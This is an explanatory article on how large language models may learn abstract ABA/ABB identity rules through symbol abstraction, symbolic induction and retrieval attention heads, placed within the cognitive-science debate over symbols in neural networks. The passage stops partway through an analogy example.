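# Symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads: how language models learn abstract rules from examples

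## The ABA and ABB test, and the parts of a transformer it involves

Symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads are components of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) proposed that these components, working in sequence with others called retrieval heads, let a model extract an abstract rule from a couple of examples and apply it to new material. If they are right, networks that nobody designed to handle symbols have learned to handle something very like them. That would bear on an almost forty-year-old dispute in cognitive science.

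Most of the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle. A model receives the text below and has to supply what comes next.

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right continuation is "ks". On each complete line the third item repeats the first, so the last line should end with its first item. This pattern is usually written ABA. If the complete lines had been "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege" and "ptest ^ yi ^ yi", the pattern would have been ABB and the answer "ixe". Both are identity rules, meaning they depend only on which items are the same. The letters A and B are arbitrary labels, so ABB could equally be written BAA.

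The complete lines are the in-context examples, or shots, so this is a 2-shot prompt. When only two rules are possible, one example is enough to show which applies. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a one-example version.

The puzzle is easy for a person, but solving it requires taking the rule from the complete lines and the answer from the unfinished one. The complete lines contain neither "ks" nor "ixe", and the unfinished line has two different items under either rule, so it doesn't show which rule applies. Copying one of those two items at random gives the right answer half the time, so a score is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds 50 percent.

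The items look odd because Yang and colleagues drew them at random from each model's own vocabulary. They also made sure that the examples in a prompt had no items in common. If the last line were "salt ^ pepper ^", the model would have seen those words together many times in training, and a correct answer might depend as much on that familiarity as on the rule. A model would not have learned from its training text to expect "ks" after "ixe". The random draw also makes an item as likely to be A as B, so its identity gives no hint about the rule. The design derives from an experiment on seven-month-old infants.

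Li and Webb showed why that last precaution matters. In some of their training sets, half of the items appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then identify the rule from the third item of the example alone, because a known A-item in third place means ABA. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 items did well on such material by learning which role each item played, so they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time.

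### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The items in the puzzle are tokens, the units in which a language model takes in and produces text. A token can be a word or a piece of a word, such as "ilege", the end of "privilege". The "^" signs and line breaks are tokens too.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands of entries. Every layer then adds something to the vector at every position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the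 Inside*, a survey of the field, write the arithmetic of one layer in a form that comes, in words, to this:

vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. Detecting that the "iac" at the end of the first line matches the "iac" at its start requires comparing different positions, so the attention heads are the natural place to look for the mechanism.

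Each component adds its output to the stream, so information stays there unless a later component cancels it. The vector at the position of "ixe" can therefore hold the token's identity and other facts, such as its place in the line, in different directions of the same space. Because the contributions are summed, an experimenter can also delete one, or replace it with the corresponding contribution from another prompt, and see how this affects the answer.

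After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. For the puzzle above, the difference between the logits for "ks" and "ixe" matters most.

### Attention heads

A layer has many attention heads, which operate in parallel. Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in all.

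At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update a given position, the head multiplies the query from that position with the key from each position up to and including it. The product, a dot product, is large when query and key point in similar directions. Softmax turns the products into weights that add up to one:

weight on position *s*, seen from position *t* = softmax over *s* of (query*ₜ* · key*ₛ* / √*d*)

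Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at position *t*. A head attends to a position when its weight on that position is large.

Queries and keys together determine where information comes from, while values determine what information moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate. The separation matters because a head can pick out a position based on one property and bring back a different one.

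### The standard induction head, and why it fails here

The best-known use of that freedom is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. If "yi ks" appears near the beginning of a text and "yi" comes up again, an induction head raises the logit of "ks".

This takes two heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "ks" now contains information about "yi". In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this information and its query from the current token. The query for "yi" therefore matches the key at the position of "ks", one step past the earlier "yi". The value at that position encodes the identity of "ks", which the head copies forward, making "ks" the favoured next token. A one-layer model cannot contain this circuit, because the induction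 head depends on the previous-token head's output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a definition. They show a model a random sequence of tokens that repeats, and count a head as an induction head if it attends from the current token to the token that followed it earlier (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). On ordinary text, the same behaviour leads the model to continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat".

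They also proposed, much more boldly, that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, the ability of a model to get better at predicting a text as it sees more of it. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models, where knocking out the heads sharply reduced in-context learning, but mainly correlational for large models, as they acknowledged.

So induction heads were an obvious candidate for solving the ABA puzzle. Their rule, "if A was followed by B, predict B after A", is already abstract in a sense, because it holds whatever A and B are. Induction heads work well even on random tokens. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes what they do as largely content-independent copying.

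An induction head fails here because the examples have no tokens in common. In the last line, "ks ^ ixe ^", a head that looks for an earlier "ixe" finds none, and the same is true of "ks". Elhage and colleagues report that when there is no earlier copy, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

The separator "^", by contrast, has already occurred five times. A head that matches on it alone will find "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe" after it. The correct answer, "ks", is missing because it comes after a line break. In the ABB version, the followers are "ilege" twice, "yi" twice and "ixe" once. Matching on the separator therefore gives "ixe" as a candidate under both rules and "ks" under neither, so it cannot tell the rules apart.

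Olsson and colleagues did consider a looser kind of induction, in which a head completes a pattern from earlier tokens that only resemble the current ones. This could work here, but only if the head treated "ks", "iac" and "ptest" as similar because each comes first in its line, since they have no similarity in spelling or meaning. Such a head would be operating on the tokens' roles and ignoring the tokens themselves, which is close to what Yang and colleagues mean by a *symbolic* induction head.

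### Variables, values, binding and indirection

Saying that a model operates on roles requires some terms from algebra and programming. Suppose a hospital notice tells the night staff to phone the on-call doctor. "On-call doctor" is a variable, a fixed label that different people can fill. Dr Mensah, who is on call tonight, is its value. The rota links the label to Dr Mensah for this one night, and that temporary link is a binding. The staff use indirection when they start from the label, look it up on the rota, and find a name that isn't in the notice. The notice can stay the same when the shift changes.

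In the puzzle, A and B are the variables and the tokens are their values. The prompt binds A to "iac" on the first line, "ptest" on the second and "ks" on the third. A model that answers by indirection first determines that A comes next, then looks up what A stands for on the last line. Programmers would call A a pointer, a stored address of content kept elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues set two requirements for symbol processing in this sense. A variable's internal representation must be the same whatever token fills it, and the variable must refer to content stored at a different location from the variable. They also assume that the model can keep track of which content is bound to which variable, since otherwise it could not use a variable to find its content.

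In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains the same ideas with school algebra. The variable x might currently equal 3, but the relationship y = x + 2 extends automatically to every other number, including ones nobody has tried. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) states the technical requirement that an operation apply uniformly to every possible value of a variable, rather than only to a stored sample.

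Marcus gives an example of what happens without such an operation. Suppose we train a standalone multilayer perceptron to output whatever binary number it receives, using only even numbers such as 0010 and 1010. It copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111, it typically returns 1110. The last digit was zero in every training case, and the network keeps producing a zero there. A person who sees the same examples concludes that the output equals the input. The network has learned something that agrees with this rule only on the training cases and ones close to them. The ABA and ABB test is meant to detect the same difference in a language model, using unfamiliar combinations of tokens in place of the odd numbers.

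### Why anyone cares about ABA

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain the mind, because thought requires symbols with internal structure and a network could at most be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. Marcus made a related case, centred on operations over variables, in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), and later extended his doubts to language models. In 2020 he criticised GPT-2, which was told that two of six frogs had left a log and three had joined, and gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Models have long since stopped making mistakes of that sort. The dispute continues because a model might give right answers either by structured abstraction or by a very good command of surface statistics, and Li and Webb, writing in November 2026, still describe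 researchers as divided over which is at work.

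## The proposed three-stage mechanism

Yang and colleagues state their mechanism as a hypothesis and then test it. They propose that three kinds of attention head work in sequence, one in the early layers, one in the middle layers and one in the late layers. For the ABA prompt, the heads should contribute the following:

```
prompt               iac ^ ilege ^ iac    ptest ^ yi ^ ptest    ks ^ ixe ^
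symbol abstraction   A     B       A      A       B    A        A    B
symbolic induction                                                       A
retrieval                                                                ks
```

Symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables. Symbolic induction heads use the variables on the complete lines to predict that the variable A comes next. Retrieval heads then fetch the token that A stands for on the last line. The last two stages both happen at the final "^", because a language model predicts the next token from the last position.

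The distances between these positions matter later. In the layout described in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), a complete example takes up six tokens, including separators and the line break, and the unfinished one takes up four. With two complete examples, the third items are the 5th and 11th tokens and the final "^" is the 16th.

### Symbol abstraction heads

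To label the second "iac" on the first line as A, a model has to detect that it matches the first item. Ordinary attention can do this because the query at the third item carries "iac", the key at each earlier position carries that position's token, and only the first item's key matches. Yang and colleagues propose that symbol abstraction heads then retrieve the matched item's place in its example (here, "first"), whereas an ordinary copying head would retrieve "iac", which the third position already has. "Same as the first item" then serves as the representation of A, and "same as the second item" as the representation of B.

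On the second line, the third item, "ptest", also matches the first item. The head returns "first" again, although the two lines share no tokens.

The position has to be relative to the example. The first item of line one is the 1st token of the prompt and the first item of line two is the 7th, so a head that returned absolute positions would label the two lines differently. The distance from the third item back to its match would work, since it is four tokens on every ABA line and two on every ABB line.

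Heads that match on tokens and pass on positions also appear in earlier work. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes two ways small attention-only transformers build induction heads. One uses the previous-token head from the standard account. The other uses a "duplicate token" head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and writes that copy's position into the residual stream. A head in the next layer then uses the position as its query.

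### Relational cross-attention

Yang and colleagues took the idea from the Abstractor, a modified transformer that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, had proposed. Two of its designers, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen, also worked on the Yang paper. The Abstractor's designers complained that standard attention mixes two kinds of information, how items relate to each other and what the items are. In self-attention, the standard form, the output at position *i* is

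output at *i* = sum over *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × value of item *j*

The weights come from comparing items, so they are relational. The values come from the items themselves. Relational cross-attention keeps the weights and replaces the values:

output at *i* = sum over *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × *s*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is a vector that identifies item *j* without describing it. Altabaa and colleagues call it a symbol, as x is in y = x². In the simplest version, *s*ⱼ depends only on item *j*'s position in the sequence. A second version uses the distance between *i* and *j*. A third picks the symbol from a small learned library according to the item's features. This lets a symbol stand for a role, but the designers concede that the symbol then also carries some information about the item.

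*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) names the general principle. A relational bottleneck is a point in a network through which only relations can pass, and it is meant to let the network learn a relation from less data. In one test, Altabaa and colleagues made 64 random vectors, gave them a hidden order, and trained networks on half of the 4,096 possible pairs to predict which member came first. The Abstractor learned to order pairs it had never seen, whereas an ordinary multilayer perceptron failed completely.

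The Abstractor has the bottleneck built into its architecture, but Llama does not. Llama's heads compute values from the residual stream, which can hold both a token's identity and its position. The hypothesis is that training gave some early heads a value matrix that keeps the position and discards the identity. Such a head would compute the same thing as relational cross-attention. Llama models encode position in the queries and keys instead of adding a position vector to the stream, so earlier components would have to write an item's position into the stream before any value could carry it.

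### A worked example

A toy head with two-number vectors shows the effect of having values hold positions instead of tokens. The token "iac" is (1, 0) and "ilege" is (0, 1). The position "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1). A query and key get a match score of 4 if they hold the same token and 0 otherwise. The example omits the separators, and the third item attends only to the two items before it.

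On the line "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", the scores are 4 for the first item and 0 for the second. Softmax turns them into weights:

weight on the first item = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6 ≈ 0.98

The second item gets the remaining 0.02. The output is 0.98 × (1, 0) + 0.02 × (0, 1), or (0.98, 0.02). Swapping the two tokens doesn't change the output, because the third item still matches the first. Under ABB, the third item matches the second, so the output is (0.02, 0.98).

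The last column below shows what the same head would output if its values held tokens, as a copying head's do.

| Line | Rule | Output when values hold places | Output when values hold tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| iac, ilege, iac | ABA | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02) |
| ilege, iac, ilege | ABA | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.98) |
| iac, ilege, ilege | ABB | (0.02, 0.98) | (0.02, 0.98) |
| ilege, iac, iac | ABB | (0.02, 0.98) | (0.98, 0.02) |

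The output depends only on the rule when the values are places, but using tokens as values would make it depend only on which token comes third, regardless of the rule.

Unlike the toy head, a real head can also attend to the third item, which matches itself perfectly. With the same scores, the first item of an ABA line would get a weight of about 0.495, the second 0.009 and the third 0.495. About half of the output would then mean "third" under either rule, but the other half would still separate ABA from ABB.

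Similar tokens are more of a problem. Suppose the first and second items on an ABA line are similar enough to score 2 instead of 0. The weights become 0.88 and 0.12, which changes the output even though the values contain no information about the tokens. So the label is fully independent of the tokens only if the matching is very sharp.

Comparison also can't explain every letter in the diagram above, because nothing earlier matches "ks" or "ixe". Yang and colleagues still label them A and B, and the retrieval stage needs those labels. But under these two rules, the first item on a line is always A and the second is always B, so an item's position on the line would be enough to label it.

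### Symbolic induction heads

By the middle layers, the third item on each complete line carries a label that reveals the rule. A symbolic induction head attends from the final "^" to those third items and retrieves their labels. In the toy numbers, both labels are (0.98, 0.02). A head that splits its attention equally between them outputs their average, also (0.98, 0.02), which means A. If one example followed ABA and the other ABB, the average would be (0.5, 0.5), which favors neither A nor B.

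The values at this stage should therefore hold variables. The head uses its queries and keys to find the third items, and it is less obvious what those should hold. Yang and colleagues considered two possibilities.

The first possibility is that the head works like a standard induction head, except that its keys contain the previous variable instead of the previous token. The last item before the final "^" is "ixe", a B, so the head would attend to positions that follow a B. In each complete line, that is the third item. Under ABB the third item is also a B, so the head would have to ignore the step from there to the next line, which starts with an A.

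Alternatively, the queries and keys could hold the position within the example. The next item is the third on its line, so the head would attend to the third item on each earlier line, regardless of which items precede it.

For ABA and ABB, these two accounts always pick the same positions, because the third item always follows a B. They differ on longer patterns such as AABA, where the variable A is followed once by A and once by B. After "A A", a head that used only the previous variable could not choose between A and B, because it would be limited to statistics about pairs of neighbouring items, called bigrams. A head that used position would attend to the third item and find B.

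Yang and colleagues used the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC to test whether the previous variable or position guides the head. The fourth item of AABA and the third item of ABCB both follow a B, so the head's keys at those two items should be similar if the previous variable guides it. If position guides it, the key at the fourth item of AABA should instead resemble the keys at other fourth items. The measurements favoured position.

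That choice affects how well the name "symbolic induction" fits. On the positional account, the head matches positions, and only the content it carries is symbolic. This makes it less like a standard induction head than the name implies, and more like the position-matching head in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*.

Other kinds of induction head also go beyond literal copying. Olsson and colleagues suggested that one head might copy literally when it reads tokens directly and behave more abstractly when it reads earlier layers' representations of them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning and which models use for tasks such as translating a word. Those heads still carry the content of a particular word, whereas a symbolic induction head is supposed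 to carry a role that any word could fill. Copying by meaning would also be of little use for a token like "ks", which hardly has a meaning.

### Retrieval heads

After the second stage, the vector at the final "^" holds a prediction of A, which cannot be output because A is not in the vocabulary. Retrieval heads convert it into a token. Their queries should hold the predicted variable, their keys the variable at each earlier item, and their values the tokens. Yang and colleagues describe this as the inverse of symbol abstraction, in which heads match tokens and pass on a variable.

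In the toy example, "ks" has the label (1, 0) and "ixe" has (0, 1). The query is (0.98, 0.02). With the same scaling, the scores are about 3.93 for "ks" and 0.07 for "ixe", so the weights are again about 0.98 and 0.02. The head writes mostly "ks", and the model's logit for "ks" rises above the one for "ixe".

Programmers call this dereferencing, or following a pointer. Yang and colleagues used "dereferencing" in the first version of their paper and "indirection" in the next.

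The toy calculation assumed that the head considers only the last line. The whole prompt has five items labelled A, two copies of "iac", two of "ptest" and one "ks". If the head matched on the variable alone, it would put about 40 percent of its weight on "iac", 40 percent on "ptest" and 20 percent on "ks", so it would favour two wrong answers. Yang and colleagues predict that retrieval heads attend within the unfinished example, but they describe the queries and keys only in terms of the variable. Something else has to mark the current line, and they don't specify what.

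### Binding variables to tokens

Yang and colleagues assume that the model can bind A to "ks", citing earlier work on how models keep track of who goes with what.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model, short passages that placed, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of them lived in. To answer, the model has to link each name to the right country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it attaches a binding ID to each pair, an internal index that means roughly "pair one" or "pair two" and doesn't depend on the names or countries. The model adds the ID to the vectors of both members:

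vector at a name = vector for the name itself + name part of ID *k*

vector at a country = vector for the country itself + country part of ID *k*

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country that has the same ID as "Bob".

If the model adds IDs in this way, an experimenter can subtract one and add another. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then swapped the IDs on the two countries. Accuracy, scored against the original pairing, fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for questions about the second. Guessing between the two countries would have scored around 0.5, so the model was consistently pairing each name with the other country. Swapping the IDs on the names as well brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

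The IDs also carried over between tasks. Vectors estimated on questions about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 0.33. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia. On one question-answering task, however, a model linked the items by a different method, which they called direct binding.

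Yang and colleagues assume that something similar happens in the ABA puzzle, with the variable playing the part of the ID:

vector at "ks" = vector for "ks" + vector for A

A retrieval head can then compute its key from the A part and its value from the "ks" part. This requires a separate vector for every token, which transformers have. An older proposal, the tensor product, binds a role to its filler by multiplication instead of addition.

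The analogy is loose, because a binding ID marks which pair an item belongs to, whereas the vector for A is supposed to be the same on every line. Binding IDs could supply the missing marker for the current line, since an ID for line three would distinguish "ks" from "iac" and "ptest". But the model would then need both kinds of label, and Feng and Steinhardt's experiments give evidence only for binding IDs.

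Later work has shown a model following a pointer much as the retrieval stage requires. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In the mechanism they call a lookback, an attention head's query holds a pointer, a key elsewhere in the text holds a matching address, and the value next to that address holds the content, or payload.

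In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct two stories. The answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink it mentioned, and the answer to the other was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. They then copied the vector at the last token from the run on the other story into the run on the original. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector held the word itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and the right answer to neither. In those middle layers the vector held something like "the first drink", and the model had not yet looked up which drink that was.

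This is good evidence that a large model can do the kind of lookup that Yang and colleagues assume. But the pointer indicated an order of mention, which raises a difficulty for the ABA puzzle. Under both rules, A is the first item on its line and B is the second. A model that predicted "the first item on this line" would behave exactly like one that predicted "A", so we can't tell from correct retrieval which of the two the pointer represents.

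Models also don't retrieve by position alone. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of linked items such as "Pete loves jam". With 20 groups in the list, a pointer to a group's position determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour in the middle. The models also used two other mechanisms, which the paper calls lexical and reflexive. The lexical mechanism uses a word in the question to find its partner, such as "pie" in "Who loves pie?". The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word itself. The last line of an ABA prompt has only two candidates, so a pointer to a position should work well there. A reflexive pointer would count against the hypothesis, because it is specific to the token and so isn't a variable.

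### What the hypothesis predicts

The table gives the main predictions for a 2-shot prompt.

| Head type | Layers | Position where the head writes | Attends to under ABA | Attends to under ABB | Output represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | third item of each complete line | first item of that line | second item of that line | variable |
| Symbolic induction | middle | final "^" | third items of the complete lines | third items of the complete lines | variable |
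| Retrieval | late | final "^" | first item of the last line | second item of the last line | token |

The mechanism requires this layer order because a head can use another head's output only if the other head is in a lower layer. If the retrieval heads were mostly in layers below the symbolic induction heads, the symbolic induction heads could not be supplying the retrieval heads' queries.

The third item matters because it is the first place where the rule is visible. Wessel notes that without a complete example there is no third item, so symbol abstraction heads have no position to write to.

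Finding one kind of head in a model is not evidence that the model has the others. Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in the small networks they trained, but in those networks a rotation of the vector at the last position replaced the other two stages.

The predictions about outputs are the most demanding, because the same answer can come from different variables. Suppose one prompt follows ABA and ends with "ks ^ ixe ^", while another follows ABB and ends with "ixe ^ ks ^". The answer to both is "ks". Symbolic induction heads should write different vectors for the two prompts, one for A and one for B, while retrieval heads should write the same vector for both. If the rule stays ABA but the two tokens in the last line swap places, the answer changes from "ks" to "ixe". The symbolic induction heads' output should then stay the same, while the retrieval heads' output should change.

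## Behaviour: what success on rule-learning tests can show

The ABA puzzle is based on an experiment on infants that Gary Marcus and three colleagues published in 1999. They wanted to know whether children too young to talk could learn an abstract pattern, as opposed to statistics about particular sounds. Sixteen seven-month-olds each listened to about two minutes of synthesised speech made up of three-syllable sentences. Half heard only ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the other half heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti".

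The infants then heard sentences of both kinds made from syllables that had not occurred in the first part, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". These came from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light, and the experimenters timed how long each infant kept looking towards the light while a sentence repeated. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern they had been hearing. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for sentences that broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds for sentences that followed it.

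Two more experiments tested simpler explanations. In the first experiment, infants could have learned a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants, because the ABA test sentences all went from a voiced consonant (like "w") to an unvoiced one (like "f") and back, as some of the training sentences did. The second experiment used syllables that ruled this out, and 15 of 16 infants again looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The infants might also have noticed only that ABB sentences contain an immediate repetition, such as "ti ti", and that ABA sentences don't. The third experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

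Marcus and his colleagues argued that statistics about syllables could not explain this, because a learner that tracks how often one syllable follows another has no counts to use when every syllable is new. They also trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a copy of its previous state, to predict the next syllable. It did well on the training sentences but failed on the new ones. They concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules about variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", and that the popular networks of the day could not do so.

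The infants had an easier task than a language model completing "ks ^ ixe ^", because they only had to notice that a sentence broke the pattern, not supply a missing syllable. Noticing this requires a comparison whose result doesn't depend on which syllables are used, which is roughly what symbol abstraction heads are supposed to provide, but it doesn't require anything like retrieval.

### The connectionist replies

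Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, quickly offered many responses. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, list eleven neural networks that researchers had tried on the infant data, including the one that originally failed, and only one symbolic model. They attribute the imbalance to the task, which is almost trivial for a program that has variables.

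Both sides accepted that a network carries what it has learned over to a new item only if that item activates some of the same units as the old ones. One line of reply was that this overlap can arise in representations the network has learned, even if it is absent from the input. Suppose an infant's hearing already registers whether each syllable is the same as the one before it. From the second syllable on, AAB then becomes "same, different" and ABB becomes "different, same", and ordinary statistics about those two labels will separate the patterns. A rule learner would also need some way to detect that two items are the same.

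Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a network to detect repetitions in strings of syllables, and its later learning carried over to new syllables. Shultz and Bale (2001), in *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences*, also reproduced the infant data with a network that had no explicit rules or variables, and concluded that the data do not favour a rule-based account over others.

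When a network succeeded, Marcus usually responded that its design already included a variable. Michiro Negishi, for example, got a recurrent network to work by coding features of the syllables as real numbers instead of on-off units. Marcus said that a unit able to take any value already amounts to a register, a slot that holds whatever the variable currently stands for. Alhama and Zuidema disagreed, pointing out that such a network transforms the number in its middle layer, so it cannot simply copy it from a slot to the output.

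They were equally critical of the rule account, which described what the infants had learned but not how they learned it. It gave no procedure for getting from sixteen sentences to the rule "X equals Z", and no mechanism for applying the rule. Twenty years after the experiment, they considered the dispute unsettled. It had become an argument about whether a device that detects sameness counts as symbolic, and more data on infants' looking times would not settle that.

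### Networks that learn equality

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, traced the early failures to how modellers had represented the items. Many of the early networks used one input unit per item, or one per feature. If a unit stays at zero throughout training, the weights leading out of it never change. When a new item switches that unit on, those weights still have their random starting values. Marcus's network, trained only on even binary numbers, had the same problem with numbers ending in 1.

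Geiger and colleagues instead gave each item a random vector, as modern language models do at the start of training. Every unit is then active for every item, so what the network learns from the training items can also apply to new ones. They tested the network only on items that had never occurred in training.

Their first network received two vectors and had to decide whether they were the same. It became nearly perfect after upwards of 1,000 examples. They also showed on paper how such a network can do it. With two-number vectors *a* and *b*, four hidden units can compute *a*₁ − *b*₁, *a*₂ − *b*₂ and the two reverse differences, and set any negative result to zero. The sum of the four is

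evidence for "different" = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂|

The sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' entries is zero when the vectors are identical and positive otherwise, whatever items they represent. For (3, 1) and (2, 5) it is 1 + 4 = 5. The network uses subtraction to compute this sum, and nothing in the network corresponds to a label such as A.

The second network had to produce ABA sequences, a task closer to the puzzle in this report, and it saw only correct sequences. An ordinary language model would fail here, because it chooses from a fixed list of items and its training would never have taught it to choose the new ones. So Geiger and colleagues made the network output a vector and took the item nearest to that vector as its answer. The network learned the pattern, but it needed tens of thousands of training examples, counting repeats, whereas the infants heard 48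 sentences.

In a third task, the network had to judge whether two pairs show the same relation, equal or unequal, so that (a, a) matches (b, b) and (a, b) matches (c, d). The psychologist David Premack had suggested that only creatures with language could do this. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues then took a network that had learned only simple equality and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It scored above chance with no training on the new task and came close to perfect within 2,000 examples. Because they had arranged the three steps by hand, this shows that a learned equality detector can be reused, but not that a network would reuse it on its own.

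These results show that a network can learn equality without built-in symbolic operations. They don't settle whether the networks developed symbols during training. Geiger and colleagues concede that an advocate of symbols could describe their networks that way, though they doubt that doing so would clarify the old debate.

### Altered analogy problems

Large language models revived the argument, with harder tests. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, who later worked on the Yang paper, reported with Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3 matched or beat students at the University of California, Los Angeles on most of their analogy problems. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the tests on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, and confirmed the effects on one of the main tasks, the digit matrices described below.

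Another task was the letter-string analogy. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". These puzzles require little knowledge beyond the alphabet, but the alphabet is very common in a model's training text, and the puzzles may be in there too. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore kept the form of the problems but changed the alphabet. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters, or replaced it with an invented sequence of symbols, and printed the new order in the prompt. A solver that had grasped the idea of "the next one along" should do about as well on these versions as on the originals.

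They did the same with digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with an empty cell that the solver fills by working out the pattern in the rows and columns. In one variant they moved the empty cell from its usual place at the bottom right. In another they replaced the digits with symbols and left out the problems that depend on counting up or down. They tested 263 people on the letter strings and 301 on the matrices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

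| Problems | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest form, all alphabets | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings with three added complications | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5 | not tested | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Digit matrices, empty cell moved | 77.1 | not tested | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4 | not tested | 79.0 | 79.2 |

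On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Complications such as doubled letters or a reversed target were hard for both people and models.

The matrices are more informative for this question. GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original problems and did almost as well when symbols replaced the digits, but its score fell by 33 percentage points when the empty cell moved. The layout may have mattered because, with the cell in its usual place, the answer is the continuation of the text, which is what a language model learns to produce. GPT-4's rule therefore has some of the content-independence that the ABA puzzle tests for, but it is narrow because it depends on the layout.

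Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on 18 story problems, in which the solver picks the story with the same causal structure as a given one. GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the right story came first and 72 percent of the time when it came second. People scored 78 percent either way. The effect of order on GPT-4's score is a clear sign of a shortcut, although 18 problems is a small sample.

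Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed a different explanation for GPT-4's errors on the letter strings. They were responding to an earlier Lewis and Mitchell paper and a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, so they didn't address the matrices. They argued that finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 might therefore understand the analogy but make counting errors.

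To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. In one shuffled alphabet, the sixth to tenth letters are b, f, z, t and n, and the 21st to 25th are p, d, i, c and s. Take this problem:

```
b f z t  ->  b f z n
p d i c  ->  ?
```

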